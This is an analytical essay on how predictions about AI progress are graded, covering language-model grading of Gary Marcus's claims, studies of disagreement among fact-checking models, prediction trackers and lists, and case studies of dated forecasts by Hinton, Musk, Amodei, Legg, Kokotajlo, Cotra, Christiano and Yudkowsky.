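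Luu found an example of the second error outside the book. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, when it was growing by about 0.2 years in the United States and about 0.3 worldwide. Luu's own grade for Kurzweil was 7%, but it covers a list of predictions from Wikipedia, so it can't be compared directly with the 86%.

Armstrong still called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because he thought even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, the reply was that there was no decent way to establish one for predictions so varied and ambiguous. The 2019 grading has the same problem. The volunteers gave their best average mark of all 105 statements to the prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue.

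## Grading by outsiders and by language models

Outside graders have less reason than Ray Kurzweil to be generous to his predictions, but grading takes a lot of time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, hired an expert to settle 100 questions about recent events. Each took an average of 13 minutes, even with help from AI. Language models extracted and graded all 2,218 claims by Gary Marcus in a dataset from March 2026. At 13 minutes per claim, one person would need about twelve 40-hour weeks to check them.

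### From an essay to a list of verdicts

A language model that grades an author must find the author's claims and rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own. It must then look for evidence and give a verdict.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a system for the first job that was built to check chatbots' answers. Claimify reads each sentence along with nearby sentences. It drops sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims opinions from the rest. It then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, Claimify has to work out who "they" are, which policy and which year. If the context wouldn't lead most readers to the same answer, it discards the sentence. Finally, it splits what remains into separate claims and puts any context it inferred in square brackets so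 that readers can see it.

Leaving out context can reverse a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. If a model extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find that he opposes healthcare regulation and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. To test whether missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and check whether the verdicts differ. Dropping the word "just" from Yann LeCun's claim about training on text could change its verdict in the same way.

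In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026) automate both jobs for the documents that companies publish before first selling shares to the public. These documents contain many claims about the future, some as vague as any made about AI. For each claim, a search program collects passages from the company's later filings and from the web, and passes up to eight to a language model. The model returns a verdict, a confidence level, its reasons and supporting quotations. The program then checks that each quotation appears in the passage, but not that it supports the verdict.

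Kannan and colleagues have two rules that would improve many scorecards. Graders may not conclude that a company broke a promise just because they lack evidence that it kept it, and they may not mark a claim "not delivered" before its deadline.

### The Marcus dataset

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by the GitHub user davegoldblatt, describes extracting "every testable claim" from 474 posts that Marcus published on Substack since May 2022. Claude graded the 2,218 claims as of 2 March 2026. As a cross-check, ChatGPT judged 164 broader themes against AI companies' documentation. No human checked the verdicts. The analysis found that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims the evidence could settle, and that his best claims were specific and technical.

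In a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage copied, the dataset's author said that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were graded as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The second figure is hard to interpret because nothing can contradict a forecast that a bubble will burst until its deadline passes, and one commenter doubted that Marcus had ever said the crash would come by early 2026. Some of the 63 claims may have had earlier deadlines or been about the present. Any forecasts without a deadline should have been left undecided.

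One commenter asked why Claude had marked particular claims as supported. In 2023, for example, Marcus wrote that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self Driving" mislead customers and may cause deaths. The record lists the claim's date, type and target and marks it "supported", but cites no source. The author replied that good evidence existed, including investigations by the American road-safety regulator, but admitted that the dataset contained none of it. "Right now it's just 'Claude said so,'" the author wrote, describing the dataset as closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict.

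The lack of sources is a more serious fault than the lack of a human check, because readers could use the sources to check the verdicts themselves. The author invited people to report mistakes. Another commenter refused, asking why strangers should do work that the author had skipped. Checking a random sample of 100 claims would have taken about 22 hours at 13 minutes each and given readers an estimate of the error rate.

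Another objection was that a language model was judging claims about language models. If Marcus is right that they are unreliable, nobody should trust Claude's verdict that he is right. The author accepted this criticism and replied only that the data was public. When someone complained about the lack of human checks, the author had said that Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security flaws and the bubble. Such agreement is worth something when the models have different evidence, but two models that learned from much of the same text can make the same mistake. AI companies' documentation is also a poor source of evidence that AI companies are overvalued.

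### Many small truths and one large claim

Several commenters thought the dataset's overall result was misleading even if every verdict in it was correct. One listed claims Claude had marked as supported, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." That is presumably a complaint about an AI-generated picture, and nobody would dispute it. Hundreds of claims like this can outweigh a few mistaken ones that matter much more.

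Most of Marcus's critics have in mind the large claim in the title of his 2022 essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. One commenter called it the "one unforgivable thing" he was wrong about. The dataset's author replied that Marcus's overall accuracy was "a distraction", that the evidence against him was strongest on this group of claims, and that he had made such claims more often as the contradictions accumulated.

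The verdict on the essay depends on how its claim is read. If it claimed that deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling (building bigger models with more data) wouldn't lead to AGI, a claim that is still open. In a later post, he conceded that he hadn't anticipated in the essay how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, might work, but he called the essay "bang on" in most other respects. A program that extracts the title as a claim has to use one of these readings, and a dataset that stores only the verdict doesn't show which one it used.

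One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim counts for less when Marcus uses it to support a false one. This would stop trivial truths from raising the score, but it would give a true premise less credit just because the conclusion is false. A model would also have to decide which claims support others, probably a harder task than grading them. Reporting the main conclusions separately from the supporting details would be simpler.

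### How far to trust a machine's verdict

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study from the fact-checking platform Lenz, tested whether leading models give the same verdict on the same claim. Lenz asked five models with web search to rate 1,000 recent claims submitted by its users as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. They were not unanimous on 63% of the 997 claims that received five usable verdicts.

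| Widest gap between two of the five verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| True and False | 3% |

Most of the disagreement was therefore between neighbouring verdicts, but the models were two or more steps apart on 23% of claims, which is a lot for a scorecard. For example, two models rated the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" false, one rated it true, and two rated it mostly true. Claude and GPT, which come from the same two companies as the models that graded Marcus, gave identical verdicts on 67% of the claims.

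The five models agreed least about claims in the middle of the scale. When at least three chose True, all five did 54% of the time, but when at least three chose Mostly True, all five did only 5% of the time. Predictions about AI often fall in the middle because they come true late, in part, or in a sense the speaker may not have meant.

A single model's confidence was little help in spotting disputed claims, since 76% of all answers had a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. The lowest confidence among the five models was more useful. On the 451 claims where all five reported at least 9, their grades were two or more steps apart only 3% of the time. A grader with limited time could have several models grade every claim and personally check those where any model reported a confidence below 9.

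The Lenz study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it measured disagreement between models, not their accuracy. Disagreement between two models usually means at least one is wrong, but all five may agree and still be wrong. Lenz also asked each model only once per claim, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would also appear between two answers from the same model.

Kannan and colleagues compared eight models with human annotators on 1,000 claims from company filings, and the models did badly. Each model agreed with the annotators on between 18% and 44% of the claims. Marking every claim "delivered" would have produced 37% agreement. The annotators marked 30% of the claims "partially delivered", while six of the models gave that verdict to only 5% to 17%. Two of the models also failed to return a usable verdict on about a third or more of the claims, which probably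 lowered their scores.

Finding the claims was even harder. Of the passages that the most precise of ten models picked out, fewer than 20% matched a claim that human annotators had marked. The model that missed the fewest claims found 83% of them, but it seems to have picked roughly five passages for every one that the annotators had marked. A dataset made this way would contain many passages that aren't claims. Most of the models in the test were small or old by late 2026 standards, so the best current ones might do better.

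Bosse and colleagues had much better results with questions whose terms they had written in advance. Three copies of a program using Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each of 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131, which a fourth program using Claude Opus 4.5 decided. The expert they hired found four mistakes in a random sample of 100. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

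Two of the four mistakes show why agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence. The expert thought three of the 100 questions had no valid answer because the data they relied on was unavailable, but the system recognised only one of these. The Gemini copies would not have thrown out any of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's terms allowed that source.

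The questions also help explain why this system did so much better than Kannan and colleagues' models. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 draft questions and kept about a tenth, after other programs removed duplicates and questions whose terms looked ambiguous or hard to settle. Few statements by AI researchers would pass that filter, so the system's accuracy of about 95% shows what models can do with good resolution criteria but is little evidence of how well they would grade Marcus's essays.

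A verdict can also change because the grader saw different evidence. In March 2026, an automatic check on Longterm Wiki's *Gary Marcus* page rated a one-sentence description of him "partial", with 75% confidence. The check found nothing about his scepticism of deep learning in the source excerpt, which it flagged as incomplete. A month later, Longterm Wiki rated the same sentence "confirmed", with 95% confidence. Nothing important about Marcus's career had changed in between. Readers who saw only the first verdict might have doubted a correct description.

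### A human grader with a model's help

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Dan Luu, who had earlier graded Kurzweil's predictions, assessed those of Zitron, one of the most widely cited AI sceptics. Luu used ChatGPT to list predictions and link to the posts containing them, then read or skimmed the posts before grading. Luu rejected some entries because ChatGPT had misread the predictions, usually in a way that would have made Zitron wrong, so grading the list without reading the posts would have been unfair to him.

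Luu still concluded that Zitron had been wrong about roughly everything. In one of the clearer cases, Google aimed for 500 million Gemini users by the end of the year. Zitron called the target so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

Luu also removed predictions that were almost certain to come true, such as Zitron's that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Because OpenAI was expected to lose money, one or the other was nearly bound to happen, and Luu thought that giving credit for it would be meaningless. The Marcus dataset kept trivially true predictions. Both policies are defensible, but a sceptic would score lower under Luu's, so comparing the two results would not show whether Marcus is a better forecaster than Zitron.

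Luu's way of grading has its own risks. Luu is openly scornful of Zitron in the post, and admits that after reading many bad arguments in a row, it is hard not to get sloppy and mistake a sound one for another error. After publication, a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5, and Luu corrected the post. The reader could catch the mistake because anyone can check Luu's reading against Zitron's posts.

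### The AI Prophecy Index

The AI Prophecy Index is a website that tracks 56 predictions by three people who have written a lot about rapid AI progress. It lists 22 by Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, 22 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment firm, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. The site labels its verdicts "AI-assisted editorial assessment" and advises readers to check the linked sources. Unlike the Marcus dataset, it gives a paragraph of evidence for each verdict, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

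One of Aschenbrenner's predictions, in the index's words, is that "Major tech companies will reach $100B+ in annual AI revenue by mid-2026", and the index marks it as confirmed. It cites revenue of $128.7 billion for Amazon's cloud business in 2025, more than $75 billion for Microsoft's Azure in its 2025 financial year, and an annual rate of more than $70 billion for Google Cloud by the end of 2025. The total is over $270 billion. The index notes that the companies may not report AI revenue separately, but counts the prediction as right "on a combined basis".

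Cloud revenue includes much that has nothing to do with AI, such as storing files and hosting websites, and the index's own figures show how much difference this makes. Azure had grown 34% in a year, so it must have taken in about $56 billion in the previous financial year, which ended in June 2024. Google Cloud's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $17.7 billion, up 48%, so a year earlier it was taking in about $48 billion a year. Together, the two businesses were taking in about $104 billion a year by the end of 2024. With Amazon's larger business included, the total was already well over $100 billion when Aschenbrenner published his forecasts in June 2024, so by the index's measure his prediction had already come true.

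The prediction may still have been right, so the fair verdict on this evidence is "not yet decidable". AI revenue was growing very fast, and all the index's figures are from before the deadline. The figures also don't show how much of the revenue came from AI, and the index's wording leaves it unclear whether the companies had to reach $100 billion together or individually.

Other entries have similar problems. The index lists as confirmed a prediction that yearly AI investment would reach $1 trillion by about 2027, based on a broad estimate of $1.5 trillion for 2025 that includes software and services. It also gives a narrower measure, the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which was about $413 billion that year. Another entry, listed as a prediction, is that no major laboratory has made numerical commitments about how much computing power or labour it will move to alignment work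 at a critical stage. That is a statement about the present, so it should not count towards a forecaster's hit rate.

The index's note on Cotra's forecast about the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad contains a logical error. It describes the 2025 result as requiring all six problems and calls solving the hardest problem a higher bar, even though anyone who solves all six has solved the hardest.

Even if every verdict were correct, the index's hit rate would be too high at first, because it counts only predictions that have already been settled. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2028 can come true early, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. Suppose someone makes ten such predictions and five will eventually come true. If three have come true by the middle of 2026, the hit rate will be three out of three, or 100%, although it will end at 50%. The index already counts the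 $1 trillion forecast for 2027 as confirmed, while Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by about 2027 remains open. Counting each prediction only after its deadline would avoid this distortion.

### A list of missed deadlines

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, from August 2026, has the opposite problem because it includes only failures. It lists 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Each had to be a falsifiable claim about AI or automation by a notable person, with a deadline that had passed and a later assessment that Keenable could cite. Elon Musk appears six times, Eliezer Yudkowsky three times and seven others twice each.

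A list like this can't give an error rate, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. Musk's six misses would mean he was wrong half the time if he made 12 dated predictions about AI in the period, but only a tenth of the time if he made 60. His six entries also don't show that he is less accurate than someone with one entry, since he may have made more predictions. To compare them, a researcher would have to collect all of each person's dated predictions, or a random sample, before looking at the results.

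People who set out to discredit someone can produce the same effect. Luu began looking into Zitron after seeing a Reddit post that listed his failed predictions, and couldn't tell whether its author had chosen them fairly. The list included a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but left out the other half of Zitron's sentence, which was about raising more money.

Keenable reports that only two of the 44 misses were too pessimistic: one by Rodney Brooks about the end of the deep-learning era, and one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus about chess. The list's own rule helps to produce this imbalance, which makes it weaker evidence that people expect too much of AI than it seems. Read strictly, the rule excludes predictions whose deadlines haven't passed. Someone who said in 2016 that AI wouldn't match the best Putnam competitors until 2051 has already been proved wrong,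 but would stay off the list until 2051. The rule would also exclude sceptics who say "never", because they set no deadline.

The count of two also seems to be wrong. Keenable includes David Levy because he lost later extensions of his 1978 chess bet against John McCarthy, although he won the bet itself. Levy was betting against the programs, so if losing an extension counts as a miss, he was too pessimistic about them.

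Some entries were not misses. Keenable counts Shane Legg's forecast as a miss but admits that Legg gave a range of probabilities and that the list grades only the early end of it. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2020 and it hasn't arrived by then, the outcome they considered 90% likely has happened. Their Brier score for that part of the forecast is 0.01, which is close to perfect. A grader who treated every 10% date as a deadline would mark a perfectly calibrated forecaster wrong nine times out of ten. Legg's own 50% date is 2028, more than a year away.

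## How dated predictions by well-known researchers turned out

A dated prediction can be wrong about direction, date or scope. The direction is wrong if things move the opposite way from what the speaker said. The date is wrong if the event comes earlier or later than predicted, and the scope is wrong if what happens is much narrower or wider than the speaker described. Someone can get the direction right, miss the date by five years and leave the scope unclear. A scorecard that records only "wrong" for that prediction leaves out these differences.

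### Hinton and the radiologists

In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning would do better than radiologists, then added that it might take ten. His wording can be checked against a video of the talk. The five years ended in autumn 2021 and the ten in autumn 2026.

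Demand for radiologists rose instead. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The same year, the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Software can match or beat specialists at finding particular problems on particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise on which scan to do, compare the results with the patient's history, talk to other doctors and answer for mistakes.

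Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His 2017 comments to The New Yorker give this account some support, since he said then that radiologists would move from perceptual work to more cognitive work. But he made those comments months after the talk in Toronto, where he gave his advice without that qualification.

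He could also argue that it is too early to judge the advice, since a doctor who began training in 2016 may work until the 2050s, but he based it on a prediction about the next five or ten years. Deep learning did become better at some of what radiologists do, so his claim about performance was partly right, but his advice was wrong because it treated reading scans as the whole job.

### Musk on AI smarter than any person

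People, including Gary Marcus, often compare researchers' forecasts with those of Elon Musk, who is not a researcher. In March 2024 Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", which gives a deadline of 31 December 2025. jessicata, who compiled the list *2025 in AI predictions*, judged the prediction "mostly false" and added that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

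That unevenness is also the best defence of Musk's prediction. By 2025 a language model knew more facts about more subjects than any one person, and some people would call that smarter. But Ajeya Cotra notes that the AI systems all failed the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. A few of the school students in the contest solved it, so on that problem, at least, AI was not smarter than every human.

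Musk's next forecast was easier to test. He said in 2025 that "digital superintelligence" might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as "smarter than any human at anything", so one ordinary task that some person does better would refute it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. With under four weeks left in 2026, this forecast looks likely to fail as well.

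### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Allowing the full six months for the first prediction, the deadlines were 10 September 2025 and 10 March 2026. Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, settle its design and judge whether it was secure, so he was not predicting that 90% of programmers would soon have nothing to do.

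Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, which could be anything from Anthropic's own to all the code in the world. One commenter on jessicata's list checked the transcript and found the wording unclear, but noted that Amodei was talking about jobs at the time and suggested reading it as 90% of economically useful code.

He also didn't say how to count it. Companies have reported the share of lines, the share of characters and the share of changes in which a programmer accepted an AI suggestion. Counting every line that a model produces would make the forecast too easy to meet. If a programmer writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and has AI generate another 9,000 lines of scripts that nobody keeps, AI writes 90% of the code, even though the programmer writes as much as before. jessicata rejected the number of lines for this reason and preferred to count code that large technology companies had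 merged into their products.

| Whose code | What companies reported around the deadline | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large software companies | Google: well over 30% in April 2025 and about half by early 2026. Microsoft: 20–30% in some projects in April 2025 | Wrong |
| Anthropic | Amodei, October 2025: 90% was "absolutely true now". Company spokesperson, January 2026: 70–90% | Probably wrong, by months |
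| Everything that models generate, kept or not | No reliable count | Not decidable |

The case for Amodei rests on the second row. In October 2025 he said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he was judging his own forecast, a month after its deadline, using figures that outsiders couldn't check. In January 2026 Anthropic gave Fortune a range for the share of all its code written by AI, and 90% was the top of that range. Another commenter on jessicata's list linked to an assessment that found the forecast untrue even at Anthropic when measured by lines of code.

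Anthropic may not be the most generous choice. The commenter who checked the transcript expected AI's share of the code to be highest at companies that write a lot of routine code, and lower where programmers are inventing something new. But Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so its staff have good reason to use it and easy access to it.

The twelve-month part also missed its deadline, since AI was writing half the code at Google, not "essentially all" of it. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the direction and, for those companies, wrong about the date by perhaps a year or less. If he meant all code, nobody can say how late the forecast is, because there is still no good count of AI-written code at banks, hospitals and governments.

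### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made its own forecast in the same month, in a submission to the White House. It reads: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission names four abilities:

- matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- using every interface available to a person doing digital work
- reasoning independently through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks
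- interfacing with the physical world.

A commenter on jessicata's list thought the first item sounded bolder than it was, because a Nobel-winning discovery takes years and the forecast covers tasks lasting weeks at most. On this reading, an AI that did two weeks of work as well as a laureate would fulfil the forecast even if it never discovered anything important.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast more precisely and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true. Its author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes the company had also predicted what would happen along the way, which would have let readers check in early 2026 whether it was on course.

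The evidence in early December 2026 is mixed. AI has solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which counts towards the first ability. Hong's result counts against the second and third, because a system with those abilities should be able to do the ordinary work of a research organisation. The fourth is worded so loosely that a program able to operate a laboratory instrument might satisfy it.

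Anthropic's forecast is "not yet decidable", and its deadline of "early 2027" has no exact end. A grader should choose an end date now, such as 31 March, before anyone knows whether the choice will help Anthropic. In 2025 Amodei gave a different deadline, saying that AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks was "quite likely" in the next two to three years. If neither forecast has come true by April 2027, Anthropic's will have failed, but Amodei's will have up to a year left.

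### Legg's forecast since 2009

Shane Legg has kept nearly the same date for longer than anyone else in this section. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution "with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". The median of a log-normal distribution falls between its mode and its mean, so his 50% date was between 2025 and 2028. In 2025 he remarked that the forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years".

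This forecast isn't due yet, and because it gives a 50% chance, it will get the same score whether or not it comes true. Legg's 2011 post also contains a forecast that can be graded now. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning by the end of 2019. He described a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple, unfamiliar problems.

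No single system did all of that in 2019. DeepMind, the company Legg co-founded, came closer in May 2022 with Gato, which could caption images, hold a conversation, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato didn't process sound, so a strict grader would require a later system. Legg had predicted one system that combined these abilities, so having each of them in a separate program by 2019 would not be enough. He was right about the direction of progress, but his date was at least two years too early.

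Legg's consistency is impressive because he chose his date at a time when few people in the field took AGI seriously, but it is weak evidence of foresight. Around 2010, dozens of people published dates, and some of them were bound to choose one that looks sensible now. Anyone recording the prediction also has to check that it still refers to the same event. Legg's 50% now applies to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do what most people typically can, which may be less than he meant by "human level" in 2011.

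### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. The story includes chatbots that many people talk to, companies spending heavily on ever larger language models, and programmers getting many copies of a model to work together. He wrote of 2026 that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned". These predictions held up, and Kokotajlo thinks the story as a whole did pretty well.

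The clearest mistake in Kokotajlo's story is that it predicted progress too slowly. It has AI learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025. In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. That isn't quite expert level, so a strict grader might count the error as slightly smaller, but the prediction was still roughly two years too late.

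A story is hard to score fairly because it has no list of predictions and no probabilities. Readers who know what happened will notice the parts that came true. A fair grader would have to split the text into claims without knowing the results, which nobody can now do for the years 2022 to 2025.

*AI 2027* contains more numbers, and its authors graded its claims about 2025 in February 2026. They found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the claims without numbers were on pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario puts two years after publication would take about 37 months.

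One of the scenario's predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out in August 2025 that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by the end of that month. The best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, roughly half the predicted increase. At the end of the year it was 80.9%, still below the prediction for August.

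Another commenter looked at the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability. The forecast's faster-than-exponential curve put this length at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, managed 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would be eight times better within five months. The doubt was justified, since the best measured figure was still only about three hours in May 2026.

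Kokotajlo and his co-authors deserve credit for publishing numerical predictions that could embarrass them. They also did well in the AI Digest survey for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Among the 138 people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, Kokotajlo came 8th. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, where they predicted faster progress than happened, as they did in the scenario.

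By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought actual progress was ahead of the scenario. They used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to calculate that the speedup was five months ahead. That estimate, about twice the historical pace overall, is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He calculated that, at 80% reliability, the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those in real work at either company. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Naam's real-work figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

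Both could be right if Anthropic is far ahead, an objection Naam discusses, or if AI can greatly speed up research while failing at many of the tasks staff give it. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. Outsiders can check the scenario's claims about 2025, but they can't check the claim that the scenario is now behind schedule until somebody publishes that evidence.

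### Cotra's forecasts and METR's changing tasks

On 13 December 2024, Ajeya Cotra recorded her forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey, in a form that others could score. Her forecasts were somewhat too high for nearly every test score. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined yearly revenue of about $17 billion, but the result was about $30.5 billion.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting value, which was too low. Cotra had multiplied it by nearly four, and the same multiple of the corrected figure would have given $24 billion, still too low but much closer. She had also misread the question as asking for the three companies' total revenue over 2025, and she noticed that this total was very near $17 billion. She decided that this was a coincidence, since she had based her answer on the starting value.

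On 14 January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. Her median forecast for the same revenue measure was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. Her forecast for METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, has caused the most trouble.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that shows success falling as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The result measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

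Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon that METR would report by 31 December 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. When she made the forecast, the record was 4 hours and 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. She knew that METR would need new tasks to measure a 24-hour time horizon accurately, but chose not to think too hard about how those tasks would affect the result.

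Two weeks later METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Higher estimates for recent models and lower ones for old models made the trend since 2023 steeper, so time horizons now seemed to have doubled every 131 days instead of every 165.

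The table shows what each trend would predict for the end of 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's release in late November 2025.

| Trend extended | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 26 hours | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 62 hours | 124 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was reasonable given the old tasks, and a little above the long-run trend. On the new tasks, the trend since 2023 passed her 80th percentile, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. Other forecasts changed too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to the new tasks first among its reasons for moving its dates earlier.

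In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast for the end of the year was much too low. Cotra, who had joined METR since making the forecast, guessed in the same post that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that her colleagues could create the tasks to measure it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a 95% confidence range of 5 to 66 hours.

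In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and Cotra's median was above that limit. In November it introduced a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

METR's November result of 27 hours is close to the median Cotra registered in January and well inside her range, so that forecast will count as a good one unless METR reports a much higher figure in December. Her March guess of more than 100 hours would look bad by comparison, but it was about tasks like METR's old ones, and the November result comes from harder tasks. It is quite possible that she was right to call the January forecast too low, but that it will be graded as correct and the March guess as wrong.

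The figure of 27 hours is also imprecise. According to Faisal, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long people take hardly change the doubling time but could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which covers more than Cotra's entire range.

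*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the steeper trends in the table. Using METR's 228 tasks, Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023, so much of the growth since then was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

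The choice of tasks can matter far more than any of this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Naam's figures for real work at 80% reliability are in minutes. A forecast of "24 hours" can therefore be graded only if it specifies the test.

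### Forecasts that were too slow

People remember failed predictions of rapid progress better than failed predictions of slow progress. One of the best-documented predictions that underestimated progress dates from November 2021, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. They looked for a question they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky wrote, "My probability is at least 16%." Christiano restated both numbers in a public post in February 2022.

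Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the last contest that counted for the forecasts. Olympiad officials graded Google's result and former medallists graded OpenAI's, but the forecasts required only one success. If Yudkowsky's number is taken as exactly 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Both forecasters were far too pessimistic about AI, as were the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose 8.6% forecast was very close to Christiano's.

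The result favours Yudkowsky by two to one, because he considered it twice as likely as his opponent did. An observer who began with no preference should now favour him by 67% to 33%, which is a modest change. The result is also weak evidence about whether progress is smooth or sudden, since someone who expected smooth progress could have misjudged how far along AI was.

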